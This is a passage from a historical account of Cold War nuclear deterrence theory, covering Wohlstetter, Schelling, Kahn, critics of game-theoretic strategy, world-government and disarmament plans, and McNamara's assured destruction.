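If only 20 per cent of its bombers survived, the country would need 2,000 to deliver 179, as the better-protected force does. If it parked the extra bombers on the same bases, the enemy could destroy most of them with the same bombs. The surviving bombers must also receive the order to attack. If the enemy's strike cut communications so badly that only 10 per cent of them received it, a force with 400 survivors would deliver 22 bombers. The table also overstates how many bombers the smaller force would deliver, because air defences can deal more easily with 64 bombers than with 256.

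### How much damage would deter

Wohlstetter argued that 45 bombers carrying hydrogen bombs might not deter the Soviet Union, even though they could still do terrible damage, because it had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. He estimated that killing half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000 would take five half-megaton weapons landing an average of two miles off target. At that rate, 45 such weapons would kill about four million. Bombers could carry much larger bombs and drop them more accurately, so the toll would probably be far higher, but shelters would reduce it. With strong shelters, he thought killing half the city would take about 60 weapons instead of five.

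He did not think Soviet leaders would accept such losses for a small gain. But he described deterrence as a comparison of risks, and they might attack if every alternative looked worse. They might be losing a war on their borders, fear that a revolt in Eastern Europe would spread to Russia, or expect an American attack. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which Roberta Wohlstetter had been studying, was an example. Zarate and Sokolski report that in 1941 Admiral Osami Nagano, the head of Japan's naval staff, compared his country to a patient who would waste away without a dangerous operation.

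Pearl Harbor shows that a government in trouble may take a gamble that outsiders consider mad. But in 1941 the United States could not destroy Japan's cities within a day, so Japan's leaders were risking a long war that they hoped to settle by negotiation. Soviet leaders would have had to gamble that almost no hydrogen bombs would get through, relying on estimates of American losses that they could not test beforehand. Wohlstetter thought an attacker would face less uncertainty than the defender, because the attacker could study American forces and choose when to strike. An attacker could learn where the bases were, but could be less sure how many crews would get away or how well untried missiles would work.

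### Dispersal, shelters, patrols and submarines

Each remedy helped at one hurdle and often made another harder, so Wohlstetter wanted a combination of them.

Dispersal made an attacker use more weapons, but he could often afford them. In the RAND paper, a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile that could destroy it cost about $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker spent about one dollar for every ten dollars' worth of aircraft he destroyed. Dispersal also multiplied the number of people who could set off a weapon by mistake.

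Hardened shelters looked more promising for missiles. Engineers had thought a structure could withstand a blast pressure of at most 30 or 40 pounds per square inch. Paul Weidlinger, a Hungarian-born engineer working with Wohlstetter's group, designed an underground silo that could withstand 200. A missile had to land much closer to damage such a silo, so inaccurate missiles were less of a threat. But because silos could not move, the protection would last only until the enemy built more accurate missiles.

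About 4 per cent of SAC's bombers were in the air at any time, including aircraft without bombs, though many people believed the figure was a third. The average bomber flew only 31 hours a month. Keeping a third of them airborne would have been extremely expensive and would have caused more accidents. A cheaper method was to keep bombers ready on the ground and send them up on any serious warning, with orders to turn back at a set point unless they received a further command. The air force called this procedure "fail-safe" because a bomber with a broken radio would return home. If crews had been ordered to continue unless recalled, one broken radio could have started a war.

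The navy's answer was Polaris, a solid-fuelled missile that a submerged submarine could launch. The first Polaris submarine, the USS *George Washington*, began its first patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles. To disarm the United States, a Soviet planner would now have to find and sink every submarine on patrol at about the same time as he attacked the bases on land. More warheads would not help him unless he knew where the submarines were.

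Wohlstetter accepted that Polaris would be good at surviving an attack but did not think it solved the problem. An attacker might jam the radio or destroy the headquarters that would send the order to fire. The missiles were small, so they could carry few decoys to confuse defences, and their limited power and accuracy made them less effective against shelters. Wohlstetter was right to worry about orders. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, addressed that problem by designing a communications network with no vital centre, which could pass messages around whatever an attack had destroyed. Defences were less of an obstacle than Wohlstetter feared, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could yet reliably shoot down ballistic missiles.

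### Why each side gains when the other is secure

Oskar Morgenstern, a Princeton economist who founded game theory with von Neumann, also wanted to move the American deterrent to sea. Kirkus Reviews (1959) described his book from that year, *The Question of National Defense*, as a plan to replace fixed bases with an "Oceanic System" of missile submarines. Morgenstern went on to argue that the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union had an invulnerable retaliatory force too.

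Suppose American bombers could destroy nearly all Soviet bombers on the ground. In a crisis, Soviet commanders would think they had to use their aircraft quickly or lose them, and a false radar report might make them launch. If their force could survive an attack, they could wait to find out whether the report was true, which would make Americans safer too. A secure Soviet force would also ease the mutual fear that Burnham had described, because American leaders would know that striking first was pointless.

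Wohlstetter agreed with much of this. He compared two countries that could each disarm the other to gunfighters in a Western, for whom it would be very risky not to shoot first. He applied the same reasoning to Thor and Jupiter, the medium-range missiles that the United States was offering its European allies in response to Sputnik. They would stand close to the Soviet Union without strong shelters and would need fuelling shortly before launch, so they could take part in a surprise attack but would probably not survive one. Soviet planners would see weapons useful mainly for striking first, and would have a reason to destroy them early. In a later reply to a critic, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, he nevertheless called overseas bases in general indispensable.

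The American government found Morgenstern's conclusion difficult to accept because it wanted nuclear weapons to do more than deter an attack on the United States. If war came anyway, it hoped to destroy Soviet bombers and missiles before they could all be used. Wohlstetter thought that such counterattacks, together with air defence and shelters, might in some wars raise the number of American survivors from 50 million to 120 million. Forces that could do this would also threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate. The government had also promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and the promise was easier to believe while an American first strike might prevent most Soviet retaliation. A secure Soviet force would therefore make a surprise attack on America less likely, but leave Europeans less sure of American protection.

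### Capabilities, intentions and the missile gap

Blackett, whose optimism Wohlstetter had criticised, replied in 1962 that Wohlstetter had not thought deeply about what nuclear war would mean. In a passage that Zarate and Sokolski quote, he doubted that Wohlstetter had ever imagined himself making the decision that Wohlstetter considered sane for Soviet leaders. Blackett objected that calculating how many bombers an enemy could destroy shows very little about whether the enemy would try. Wohlstetter's reports distinguished capability from intent more clearly than this suggests. The 1956 report stated that the vulnerability of American bombers did not mean an attack was coming, and that Soviet intentions were a separate matter.

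His defenders can add that planners have to allow for bad cases, because a government can change its intentions in a week, while moving bases or building submarines takes years. This is a good argument for precautions that are fairly cheap and threaten nobody, such as better warning or stronger shelters. It is a weaker argument for building more missiles, because the other side must then plan for its own worst case.

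Many Americans did draw the second conclusion. The editors who reprinted the RAND paper in an air force magazine in February 1959 wrote that deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". Senator John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap", an expected Soviet lead in long-range missiles. He said in 1958 that the gap would begin in 1960, and in 1960 that the danger would become critical in 1961, 1962 or 1963.

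Wohlstetter objected to the phrase "missile gap," and to the way Kennedy measured it, in a memorandum on Kennedy's speeches from about 1960. A country could have more missiles than its enemy and still be unable to retaliate, he wrote, or have fewer and retaliate easily. The word "gap" also suggested a brief period of danger followed by safety, whereas he expected the force to need protection indefinitely. But he accepted the forecast behind the phrase, that the Soviet missile force would grow faster. He called the existing American programme inadequate and supported spending several billion dollars more a year. He did not invent the missile gap, but his warnings made the alarm about it more believable.

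Outsiders could do little to check such warnings. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the magazine *Dissent*, criticized strategists such as Wohlstetter and Morgenstern for writing as if they were reporting the findings of an expert discipline, which could lead a casual reader to attribute any opposition to bias or ignorance. Wohlstetter himself had shown how secrecy could mislead a capable critic, using the example of Blackett, who doubted in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb could fit on an intercontinental missile when the government already knew that it could.

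Secrecy hid Soviet weakness too. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Earlier forecasts had run into the hundreds. The missiles stood above ground and took hours to prepare. The United States had less to fear from a Soviet first strike than Wohlstetter had thought, but by Morgenstern's reasoning it had to worry that Soviet leaders might feel pressed to use their small, exposed force early in a crisis.

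## Surprise attack and believable threats, 1957–1962

Albert Wohlstetter's group had estimated how much a surprise attack could destroy, but not how frightened a government would have to be to launch one. The economist Thomas Schelling took up that problem in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether two governments that both preferred peace could still reason their way into war because each feared the other was about to attack. He included the paper in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), along with essays on how to make a threat that an opponent will believe.

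### The burglar downstairs

Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, so one of them may fire in self-defence even though neither would have fired for any other reason. Partners who could each run off with the firm's money are in much the same position.

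Schelling modelled two players who calculate calmly and found that their fears of surprise attack need not reinforce each other, though it seems obvious that they must. He valued peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a war that both start at once at 0, and being caught by surprise at −0.5. He also gave each side a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, accident or aims that others had misjudged.

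If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, a government that plans to hold back can expect 0.64, and one that plans to attack can expect 0.4. Both hold back, and each can see that the other will. If one side's chance is 80 per cent, its rival does better to attack. The first side can work this out too, so both attack at once. In this example, thinking about the other side's fears adds nothing to the original danger until the chance passes 50 per cent, when war becomes certain.

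Calm reasoning therefore does not turn a small fear into a large one, contrary to what Burnham supposed. But Schelling found that small fears can grow if people react to danger nervously instead of calculating. The burglar sees the householder's hand shake and becomes jumpier himself. Fears can also grow in a government that decides by vote, because more of its members favor attacking as the situation becomes more alarming.

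His most fully developed case was a warning system that makes mistakes. Radar crews have to decide how much evidence of an attack to require. Requiring less makes them less likely to miss a bomber but more likely to mistake a seagull for one. A frightened government will require less evidence, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake and gives its rival a reason to require less too.

Suppose each side starts with a 6 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, then adds half the chance it sees of the other attacking. Each side's chance rises to 9 per cent, then 10.5, then 11.25, and settles at 12. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, the figure settles at 60 per cent. If each adds all of it, the figure climbs until war is certain. These numbers are only an illustration, but they fit Schelling's condition for stability, that the product of the two sides' responses must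 be less than one.

In one version of the model, two equally suspect rivals who had to have identical warning systems would both be better off with none. They could hardly enforce an agreement to go without, because the danger depends on how long an officer will wait to be sure, which nobody can inspect beforehand. A side might discover a breach only when the war began. Schelling therefore preferred measures that both sides could see, such as forces poorly suited to surprise attack. He even thought that a rich country might gain by paying for a warning system its rival could not afford.

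### How afraid a government has to be

A simpler calculation, not Schelling's own, generalizes the earlier example of Burnham's two powers. Suppose a country would lose *L* if its rival struck first, and would lose *C* to retaliation if it struck first itself. If the rival will strike with probability *p*, the country's expected loss is *p* × *L* if it waits and *C* if it strikes, whatever the rival meant to do. Striking first therefore has the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

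| Situation | *C* | *L* | Fear needed before striking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's forces are vulnerable | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| The rival's forces are partly protected | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| The rival's forces are secure | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Partly protected forces, plus some exposed missiles | 50 | 125 | 40% |

Burnham and the deterrence theorists could agree that leaders reason this way and that *L* is enormous, but they differed over *C*. Burnham's leader expected to crush the enemy in one blow, so *C* was small compared with *L*. In the first row, a suspicion of 10 per cent is enough for war, and two hostile governments will often be that suspicious. Brodie and Wohlstetter thought that governments could push *C* close to *L* by making their forces hard to destroy, as in the third row. The mistaken launches in the earlier illustration settled at 12 per cent, which would be enough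 to start a war between the vulnerable countries but not between the secure ones.

Bigger bombs that double both *C* and *L* do not change this result, because the ratio stays the same. The hydrogen bomb gave a greedy aggressor more to lose, as Churchill hoped, but it did not by itself make a frightened government more willing to wait.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Schelling's RAND colleague Ellsberg (1960) called the threshold the "critical risk" and used it to judge weapons. The last row of the table follows his example of unprotected American missiles in Europe, which Wohlstetter had also criticised. These missiles raise *L* for the Soviet Union but hardly change *C*, so the threshold falls.

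Ellsberg also pointed out that avoiding nuclear war can become less attractive. For example, leaders who face a revolt or a defeat on their borders might count even the absence of nuclear war as a loss of 30. If *C* is 50 and *L* is 100, the probability of enemy attack at which they would strike first falls from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent.

The calculation leaves out the people the attack would kill on the other side and the chance that waiting another hour would bring better information. Both omissions make striking first look better than it is.

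### Threats that nobody would believe

Secure forces gave the Soviet Union a strong reason not to attack the United States. But if both sides had them, it became harder to believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over Berlin. William Kaufmann had raised this problem of credibility in 1954, and Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, made it central to his work. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, distinguished three kinds of deterrence:

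- Type I deters a direct attack on the United States.
- Type II uses the threat of nuclear attack to deter extreme provocation elsewhere, such as an invasion of Western Europe.
- Type III deters lesser acts by limited responses that make them unprofitable.

Kahn imagined a new Berlin crisis in which the United States could deter a direct attack but do little else. American diplomats would hint at something very violent without saying what, because nobody would believe a specific threat. Kahn compared the situation to a non-aggression treaty with the Soviet Union, guaranteed by almost 200 million American hostages.

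His main remedy was to prepare to fight a nuclear war and recover from it, with shelters for the population and forces that could credibly start one. He also thought Americans had overlooked a threat they would have every reason to carry out. If the Soviet Union humiliated them in Berlin, they could raise military spending to about $100 billion a year and draw NATO closer together. Gaining the city would then have strengthened the Soviet Union's enemies, much as the Korean War had.

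An American force able to strike first would reassure Europe but frighten Soviet leaders. If shelters and accurate missiles cut American losses from striking first from 90 to 30, an American president might strike if he saw a 30 per cent chance of a Soviet attack. Ellsberg objected to Type II deterrence because it could make a direct Soviet attack more likely.

### Giving up the choice

Schelling thought that a government could make a threat believable, even one that it would suffer for carrying out, by leaving itself no way to back down. An army that burns the bridges behind it shows the enemy that it cannot retreat. American troops in Europe served as a "trip wire" because a Soviet invasion would draw the United States into war whether or not it still wanted to fight. A government could also stake its honour on a promise, or give the decision to whoever was most determined to carry out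 the threat.

The principle also works against threats. Schelling cited an old English law that made it a serious crime to pay off pirates on the coast. The law looks cruel to the victims, but pirates gain less by threatening people who dare not pay. A secret ballot protects voters in the same way, because a bully cannot tell whether they obeyed.

Kahn took the idea to its limit in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He supposed that for perhaps $10 billion, engineers might bury a device that could kill everyone on earth and connect it to a computer and to sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would die too, and he could not hope that an American president would lose his nerve.

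To deter lesser offences, the Americans could publish a list of everything the Soviet Union must not do and program the computer to enforce it. The Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own list. Kahn expected the first rule on each list to forbid the other side's machine.

According to a Hudson Institute summary of the book, Kahn held that a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. The machine does well on the first three tests but is not controllable, because one failure would kill everybody before anyone could intervene. Kahn reported that people rejected it almost unanimously. He wanted them to notice that a "homicide pact", under which a nuclear attack leads automatically to the destruction of both countries, has many of the same faults. The film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) parodied the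 machine, and many people have since assumed that Kahn recommended it.

### Leaving something to chance

A government that threatens certain war over a small matter may have to choose between fighting a catastrophic war and being exposed as a bluffer. If it says only that it may go to war, it admits that it is still free not to. Schelling saw a middle course, in which a government takes steps that make war more likely whether or not it wants one.

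In his example, two people are in a boat, and the first threatens to drown them both unless the second rows. The second will not believe him. But if the first rocks the boat until it might tip over, the threat becomes believable because he no longer fully controls what happens. A one-in-twenty risk of general war may likewise be enough to stop an aggressor, and if it is not, the odds are still nineteen to one that both countries escape.

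Suppose both sides count general war as a loss of 1,000, and control of a disputed city is worth 10 to the attacker and 20 to the defender. The attacker should give up once the risk of war passes 1 per cent, while the defender can tolerate up to 2 per cent. A risk between 1 and 2 per cent will therefore protect the city, although neither government would fight a general war for it. But neither side knows the other's figures, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own stake.

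Schelling gave limited war a new purpose on this basis. Critics of massive retaliation had wanted armies that could win local wars without nuclear weapons. He thought even a force that expected to lose could deter, because any fighting between great powers might escalate out of control. He pictured the forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off a general war, with the chance rising as the enemy advanced. An armoured column sent to reopen the road to Berlin might achieve little on the ground but still give Moscow a reason to settle.

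Schelling also changed the usual picture of brinkmanship, the practice of going to the edge of war to make an opponent back down. He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the drop, rather than the cliff people had imagined, where a statesman could stand safely and decide whether to jump. Anyone who walks down the slope may fall and drag down the opponent roped to him.

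Such threats are harder to use to make an opponent do something than to keep him from starting something, because the government making the threat may have to create the danger and keep it going until he complies. Schelling considered a 1 per cent risk of disaster for each week of refusal. If the opponent held out for a year, the total risk to both sides would be 41 per cent, so the method is tolerable only if he can comply quickly. One success does not show that the method is safe, and Schelling compared that conclusion to surviving one round of Russian roulette and deciding that the game is harmless.

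Schelling's case for secure forces is in tension with his case for threats that leave something to chance. Secure forces reduce the danger that a crisis will end in a war nobody wants, and such threats depend on that danger. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 magazine article, he called for forces that would not go off like a fireworks factory when someone lights a match. If both sides had such forces, a skirmish near Berlin would frighten them less.

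He could answer that some danger would always remain. A decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff have finished, or how an officer uses his delegated authority. This helps explain why governments might be cautious even when nobody had made a believable threat. It is less useful as advice, because a president who sends a column towards Berlin cannot tell whether he has raised the risk of war to 1 per cent or to 10.

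### The game of chicken

Bertrand Russell thought nobody should take such risks. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) he compared Dulles's brinkmanship to a sport he had heard was popular with "youthful degenerates". Two drivers speed towards each other along a white line, and the first to swerve earns the other's contempt and a shout of "Chicken!" In the passage Lackey reprints, Russell observed that the boys risk only their own lives, while statesmen risk the lives of hundreds of millions of other people. He blamed both sides for playing. They might survive a few rounds, he wrote, but sooner or later both would fear losing face more than annihilation.

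Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* credited Russell with the story, and Lackey, who searched the main strategic works of the period, found no earlier version. But Kahn and Schelling were interested in how to play the game. Schelling had already used motorists to explain commitment. A driver who wants another to give way can threaten him without words by losing the ability to stop. Kahn returned to the game in *On Escalation* (1965), which, according to The New York Review of Books, described escalation as a competition in taking risks. His skilful driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. This wins the game if the other driver sees it and has not done the same.

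Lackey objects that Schelling's threats are rational for one side but disastrous if both use them. He also accepts that Russell's advice not to play chicken does little to help a country whose opponent has already started playing. A driver does best to keep going if the other is sensible enough to swerve, so the more obviously reasonable one side is, the more the other gains by exploiting it.

Chicken also differs from the burglar problem in that a driver who is sure the other will keep going should swerve, while a government with a low threshold that is sure of an attack should attack first. Brinkmanship therefore works only while a crisis resembles chicken. The risk meant to make leaders back down gives them a reason to attack if they come to think that war is imminent and that the first strike will decide it.

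### The quarrel over the models

Many readers found such reasoning repellent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) reports that James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, called Kahn's book "a moral tract on mass murder". But the writer Ralph Lapp grouped Kahn with the disarmers.

Some of the most serious criticism came from people who knew game theory well. Zagare (2017), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, includes Morgenstern himself in the backlash. Another critic was Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist who had written introductions to game theory. According to The New York Review of Books, Rapoport objected in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) to forcing world politics into the shape of a game and to an idea of rationality that left out human feeling. The National War College, which trained senior American officers, reprinted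 *Chicken a la Kahn* (1965), his attack on Kahn's later book, for its courses.

The political scientist Philip Green set out the case in detail in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*. To compare strategies, an analyst has to put numbers on what each government values, and Green saw no practical way to do this for something like national survival. He thought it "heroic" to assume that most leaders of every nuclear power would, most of the time, rationally pursue exactly the ends that deterrence required. Governments also gather and pass on information under pressures that distort it. And leaders do not choose freely at each moment, since earlier events may already have settled the result.

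Green accused Kahn of making up the figures he needed. Kahn's estimates of the deaths from a likely attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million. He also admitted that his study of civil defence had not examined how the different effects of an attack would interact.

Schelling had run experiments, but Green doubted that they applied to the Cold War. In one, two people had to divide $100 into two piles without communicating, and kept the money if their divisions matched. They often agreed, usually by choosing an obvious split such as half and half. Schelling suggested that enemies might settle on limits in war the same way, for instance by not using nuclear weapons at all. But Green pointed out that Schelling's players shared a culture, risked little and had no quarrel. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch made his players hostile to one another, he reached almost the opposite conclusion to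 Schelling's.

Schelling had answered some of this in advance. He wrote in 1960 that assuming rational behaviour might produce a good approximation of reality or a caricature, and that readers would have to judge which. He defended the assumption as a productive way to build a theory and wanted people to use the results as a "bench mark" for studying what governments actually did. It could also help them describe irrationality more exactly, since Hitler, the French parliament, a bomber commander and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor might all depart from reason in quite different ways.

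Ellsberg described his model as a machine for asking useful questions, not for providing answers. He added that officials tended to reject such frameworks as too simple and then rely on much cruder ones that they never wrote down. The mathematician Morton Davis made a narrower defence of game theory in his exchange with Harding. He wrote that the theory takes the players' attitudes as given, whether hostile or compassionate, and that whoever applies it must first check that the assumed attitudes match those of the real players.

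These replies support some conclusions better than others. Protecting a retaliatory force clearly raises the threshold for attacking it, even without exact values for *C* and *L*. Schelling also dropped the assumption of a single calculating mind where it mattered most, in his account of how small fears grow through nerves, votes and false alarms. A policy of deliberate risk depends much more on numbers that nobody had. To judge whether a move towards the brink was worthwhile, a government would have had to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened and guess how an opponent it barely understood would see the same danger.

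## Arms control and assured destruction, 1958–1972

Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, wanted to take nuclear weapons away from governments rather than improve deterrence. He had advised Henry Stimson during the war. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*, report that Stimson told him in the summer of 1944 to go home and work out how to stop all future wars. Clark and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, published their answer in 1958 as *World Peace through World Law*.

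### The last blueprints

*World Peace Through World Law*, by Grenville Clark and Louis B. Sohn, was a draft of a new United Nations Charter. Its 525 pages set the old and new articles side by side and add seven annexes, according to Bingham's favourable review (1959). Bertrand Russell's *Has Man a Future?* (1961) sketched a rival scheme, but only to show that a constitution able to prevent war was possible.

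| Feature | Clark and Sohn, 1958 | Russell, 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats in the assembly | 30 for each of the four most populous nations, falling to one for the smallest | Nine regional federations, with seats in proportion to population |
| Executive | A council of 17, which the assembly elects and can remove; no veto | An executive that answers to the legislature |
| National forces | A tenth of all forces and weapons goes each year for ten years, leaving only police | Police only, with a right of inspection |
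| World force | 200,000 to 600,000 professionals and a reserve | Mixed-nationality units; senior commanders mostly from small countries |
| Disputes | A stronger world court, a conciliation board and a tribunal for political quarrels | A court with the authority of national courts, and an international criminal law |

Each plan's allocation of seats was meant to win acceptance. Clark and Sohn capped each country at 30 representatives, so about 175 million Americans would have had as many as some 650 million Chinese. Russell set no cap, so China would have had more than three times as many seats as the United States and Canada together. Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, explains that citizens would elect Clark and Sohn's representatives and that governments could not instruct them. But Soviet voters had only one candidate, so the 30 Soviet members would probably have voted together while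 the 30 Americans split.

Clark and Sohn's timetable was fairer than the American and Soviet plans of 1946 because everyone would disarm at the same rate. But hidden weapons would become a bigger problem as disarmament went on. If two countries each declare 1,000 bombs and one hides another 100, the cheat starts with 10 per cent more. After nine years of equal cuts it has 200 bombs against 100, and after ten it has 100 against none. Clark and Sohn therefore wanted a United Nations agency to keep some nuclear weapons, which the assembly could release to the peace force if a country used or threatened to use its own. Their disarmed world would still have relied partly on deterrence.

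Critics repeated Niebuhr's objection. Lehman (1958), in *World Peace Through World Law*, argued that nations needed shared values before they could accept common institutions, and that giving up all arms would mean "the destruction of the state itself". *Peace Through Law*, a 1958 review in The Spectator, observed that two-thirds of the world's people were asserting their sovereignty rather than surrendering it. Decolonisation bore this out. In 1960 and 1961 alone, 22 new countries joined the United Nations, according to *The General Assembly*, a chapter on UN reform.

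Arthur Larson, a former Eisenhower official, admired the plan's courts but thought no government, including his own, would soon let a majority of others change its legal rights. Writing in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American academic journal *Daedalus*, he proposed building up treaties and courts first. He noted that states had disobeyed only one final judgment of the International Court of Justice. But the court heard about one and a half contested cases a year, and states could decline to appear, so its record shows that governments obey rulings in disputes they can accept losing.

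Russell still expected scientific civilization to perish if nations kept their own armies, but he no longer suggested forcing anyone into a world government. He wrote that a victor might once have imposed one, but that this became impossible when both sides had the hydrogen bomb.

Some feared that the world army Russell proposed would seize power. He replied that every state runs this risk and that the leading ones had controlled their generals. That is a reasonable answer for countries whose soldiers already feel loyal to the state, but a new world government would have to create that loyalty. Russell admitted that it would also have no outside enemy to unite its citizens. He hoped that schools could teach people to fear poverty, disease and the return of war instead.

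The first steps Russell proposed were much more modest. He wanted the powers to declare that a nuclear war would achieve nothing anyone wanted, and then to avoid provocations for two years. Meanwhile, a committee of four Western, four Eastern and four neutral members would look for bargains that gave neither side a net gain. He accepted that any settlement had to preserve the existing balance of power. His near-term proposals were therefore close to what the strategists wanted.

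### Disarmament on paper

Some politicians used similar language. Russell quotes Harold Macmillan, then British defence minister, telling Parliament in 1955 that disarmament needed an authority with real power. Macmillan added that if this amounted to something like world government, it was none the worse for it. In September 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed at the United Nations that all states disarm completely within four years. The General Assembly endorsed the goal, which diplomats called general and complete disarmament.

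In 1961 John McCloy of the United States and Valerian Zorin of the Soviet Union agreed on eight principles for negotiating disarmament. States would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and would supply troops for a United Nations peace force. They would disarm in stages, balanced so that no state gained an advantage, and no veto could stop the inspectors. World BEYOND War's *World Peace Through Law* notes that the General Assembly passed the statement on 20 December 1961 and that only the peace force would have had military force usable between countries.

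Baratta calls the McCloy–Zorin agreement a complete plan and blames its failure on the insecurities of a lawless world, the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War. But McCloy and Zorin had agreed only on what a plan should contain, and they had already split over inspection. McCloy wanted inspectors to check the weapons each country kept as well as those it destroyed. Zorin refused, calling this espionage, and McCloy dropped the demand from the joint text but stated in a letter that the United States still held to it. Under the Soviet terms, inspectors could have watched a country burn 300 bombers without learning whether it had 100 left or 1,000.

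Both governments had military reasons for their positions on inspection. Inspectors who counted the few Soviet long-range missiles would also have shown American planners where to aim. The United States could not safely reduce its forces without knowing what the Soviet Union kept.

The full drafts the two governments presented in 1962 were further apart. The Soviet draft abolished every means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage, which would have left Western Europe facing larger Soviet armies without the American nuclear threat. The American draft cut major weapons by 30 per cent in the first three years, which preserved the American lead. The two governments had already disagreed, in talks on a nuclear test ban, about who would command an international body. The Soviet government wanted three heads of inspection, one Eastern, one Western and one neutral, who could act only if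 all three agreed.

Governments never formally gave up the goal of disarmament. In Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which *The General Assembly* quotes, the parties promised to pursue negotiations on "general and complete disarmament", although by then nobody was negotiating seriously about it.

### Szilard's regulated stand-off

Leo Szilard's change of position shows why some former supporters of world government stopped waiting for it. In 1947 he thought a world government would very likely exist before the end of the century, and that the question was whether it could come without a third world war. By February 1960, when he published "How to Live with the Bomb and Survive" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he expected the great powers to keep their bombs for a long time. He argued that once both sides had rockets that could survive a surprise attack, the main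 danger would be a local war that spread.

Szilard wanted the two sides to limit that danger by agreeing on rules for retaliation. If the Soviet Union invaded a country under American protection, the United States might announce that it would destroy a stated number of Soviet cities, after giving their inhabitants time to leave. The Soviet Union could then destroy the same number of American cities, and both sides would stop.

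The idea sounds grotesque, but it made the threat easier to believe, because a president might sacrifice two empty cities to defend Europe. It is weakest at the last step, where a government that had just lost two cities would have to accept the loss as a fair exchange, in the middle of a war and with thousands of bombs still available.

Szilard still did not like the stand-off, but he hoped it would last long enough for the powers to settle their disputes and disarm. When he met Khrushchev in New York that October, he suggested a direct emergency line between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963.

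### Stability as the goal

A group of American scientists and strategists turned the safer management of nuclear weapons into a field of study. The journal Daedalus devoted its autumn 1960 issue to the subject. Its editor, Gerald Holton, wrote that nobody could have assembled papers of that range and quality a year earlier. Most of the contributors met for two days in May to debate one another's drafts. The contributors included Kahn, Schelling, Kissinger and the physicist Edward Teller, but also Sohn and Erich Fromm, a psychoanalyst who argued for unilateral disarmament.

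Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the field of arms control its usual definition in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), as military cooperation between possible enemies to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. Either cutting weapons or adding safer ones might serve these aims. Replacing 100 exposed missiles with 200 in submarines would enlarge an arsenal but make both sides less tempted to strike first.

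Contrary to the usual view, this reasoning implied that disarmament becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink. A country that secretly builds 50 extra missiles gains very little if each side has 500 protected ones, but it may be able to disarm its rival if each side has only ten. Schelling and his colleagues could therefore support moderate cuts and oppose deep ones. They could also pursue some improvements without a treaty, and the agreements they wanted were limited enough for governments to check.

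Not all the contributors thought stability was enough. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became Kennedy's science adviser the next year, wrote in the foreword that each power was running an arms race with itself, because it had to assume that the other would soon match whatever it invented. He wrote that another major war would certainly come if countries kept drifting. Einstein had started from nearly the same premise in 1945, but Wiesner concluded that a quarter of the money and manpower going into the arms race could secure a lasting peace within a lifetime, if governments started with partial agreements and learned from them.

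Donald Brennan, a mathematician who guest-edited the issue, distinguished several things that people meant by survival. He thought unilateral disarmament might save lives but would probably not save a country's political system or its standard of living. Russell and Hook had argued more heatedly over the same question. Stability appealed to people on both sides of that argument because, as long as deterrence held, nobody had to give up either life or freedom.

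Even federalists began to treat deterrence as a serious option. *Peace* (Van Slyck, 1963), a discussion guide for a fund that promoted Clark and Sohn's ideas, presented "stabilized deterrence" as a tacit form of arms control and listed it alongside their plan.

### McNamara's number

Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in January 1961 and wanted to know how many nuclear weapons the country needed. He first favoured aiming at Soviet forces rather than cities, and said so publicly in June 1962, hoping that Soviet commanders would then spare American cities. But under this policy the air force could cite every new Soviet missile as a reason to request more American ones. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers and land-based missiles, wanted as many as 10,000 Minutemen, new missiles kept in underground silos.

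McNamara needed a standard that did not rise with the number of Soviet targets. From about 1963 his staff used *assured destruction*, the ability to destroy a set share of the Soviet population and industry after absorbing an attack. In 1965 he told Congress that destroying a quarter to a third of the population and two-thirds of industry would be enough. By 1968 he had lowered this to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry.

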